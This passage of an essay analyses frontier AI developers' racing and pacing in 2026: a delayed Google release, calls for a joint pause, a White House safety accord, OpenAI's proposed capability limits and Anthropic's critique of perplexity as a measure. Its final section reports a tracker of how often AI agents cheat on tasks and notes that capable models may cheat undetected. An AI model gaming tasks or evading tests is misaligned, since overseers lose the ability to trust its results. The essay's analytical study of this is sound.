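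Google delayed the public release of a model in the autumn of 2026, while it was trying to regain ground. According to IBTimes UK's *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (2026), it first gave Argon only to selected cyber defenders and partners while it ran further tests. It released the model publicly 13 days later. In the single-choice models with high enmity, a laggard with nothing to lose would not have waited.

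However, Google gave up little by waiting. Two weeks of progress amounts to less than one point on Epoch's index, and Google had already received publicity for matching OpenAI's score. It might also have needed the time to prepare enough computing power for a full launch. The example shows that a follower will accept a short delay, but it doesn't show whether one would accept a delay of three months.

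### Calls to slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei both spoke in favour of a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei also suggested that the two of them could reach an agreement if American export controls kept advanced chips from China. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, they described a coordination problem between two firms and doubted that a third would take part.

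Such remarks are weak evidence of what either would do. A promise of restraint requires no sacrifice if nobody expects its condition to be met. Keeping chips from China would also handicap Anthropic's and Google's competitors, so a self-interested executive might recommend it without caring about a pause.

The appeal for "pacing the frontier" followed in September, calling for developers to move more slowly than they could so that safety work could keep up. She Zongming writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all made a show of wanting to slow frontier AI while taking turns releasing the world's best closed model. That month, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

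One explanation is hypocrisy, and another is that these companies are in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where everybody would be better off pacing together but racing is also an equilibrium. A company in that position can sincerely ask for a common slowdown and keep racing until it gets one. New releases don't prove that companies are racing, since firms that pace still make progress, and developers had started work on the autumn's models long before the appeal.

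The pace of later releases is better evidence, and it shows no slowdown yet. According to the dates in Raschka's comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 came 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 came 69 days after Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 was also above the earlier trend in capability.

President Donald Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the accord has four layers of oversight and reports that the White House was considering making it binding.

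The Accord only partly fits the models of pacing. Outside audits could give each company better information about what its rivals are building, and Fudenberg and Koh found that better information makes restraint easier to sustain. But the Accord doesn't limit speed, so the audits have no agreed restraint to verify. And in Gan's simulation, racing developers offset part of a safety requirement by going faster. The companies may instead have signed to head off stricter legislation or to influence it.

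Chinese developers are outside the Accord, although the best Chinese model is only about three months behind. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump turned down calls for cooperation with China even as he announced the agreement. American companies that slowed down together would therefore face the same problem as the leader in Gan's model, because they could wait only a few months before a foreign follower caught up.

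### A limit, and how to measure it

According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before each limit was raised.

OpenAI's proposal resembles the safety threshold in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, except that both firms in the model know where the threshold is. Under the proposal, somebody would have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, and developers near the threshold would have a strong incentive to argue that theirs were.

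Everyone would also need to agree on how to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity generally means a more capable model.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published the company's own figures on this measure and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Such training can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting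 text.

Kaplan's last objection is serious because two developers could both stay at the agreed perplexity and still race through reinforcement learning. Each would see its rival complying while the rival's real capability rose, much like the hidden progress that weakens pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A combined index such as Epoch's would be harder to evade, but developers could keep arguing about which tests to include.

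Both companies' positions also match their interests. When OpenAI made the proposal, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had the best public scores. A follower gains when the leader has to wait, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* a leader that is far enough ahead prefers to race. OpenAI therefore had a reason to want a limit, and Anthropic had a reason to criticize the measure. These interests don't make the proposal insincere or the criticism wrong, and Anthropic did publish its figures when it could have refused.

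Some critics think the real purpose of safety rules is to protect the leading companies. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that would favour it. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made a similar charge the following month and warned that such regulation could eliminate open models. Leading developers do have a motive. In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis described the fear that capable open models would turn AI into a commodity and erode the leaders' profits.

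The charge that OpenAI's proposal would protect incumbents is less convincing against a limit on the frontier. A limit would bind the most capable developers first, while followers could continue until they reached it, so it would narrow the gap that makes the leaders profitable. The charge is more convincing against the requirement to prove that safeguards are adequate. A company with thousands of employees can afford the necessary tests more easily than a newcomer can, and an open-weight developer can't withdraw a model after release or stop users from removing its safeguards. Whether the proposal would protect incumbents depends mostly on who has to provide the proof, and at what level of capability.

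### Do laggards' models behave worse?

If developers that fall behind cut more corners, their models might behave worse. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan began publishing in December 2026, compares how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the model cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
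| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

At first sight, the table supports the prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic have been at or near the front and their models seldom cheat, while Elon Musk, who controls xAI, said in November that even the company's next Grok model was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5.

But a weaker model has more chances to cheat. Suppose every model cheats only when it can't find an honest solution, and then half the time. A model that can solve 98 percent of the tasks will cheat in 1 percent of runs, and one that can solve 20 percent will cheat in 40 percent, even though both developers took equal care. The bias could also run the other way, if more skilful models cheat in ways that the test doesn't detect.

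A developer's place in the race explains little about how often its models cheat, as Google's two entries show. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, though they are only a few months apart. Google's position improved over those months, but the models also differ in size, price and training. The order at the top of the table doesn't follow capability either. Fable 5.2 had the best public scores but cheated about five times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra.

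At least one follower has given up some capability for safety. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The loss was modest, since the previous model scored only 33 percent, and the change may have made the model easier to sell to cautious businesses.

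A fairer test would count only the tasks that every model can solve honestly. It would also follow the same developer before and after it gained or lost the lead, and record how long it spent on safety work each time. Gray Swan's tracker could eventually supply the task data, but only the developers have the records of their testing.
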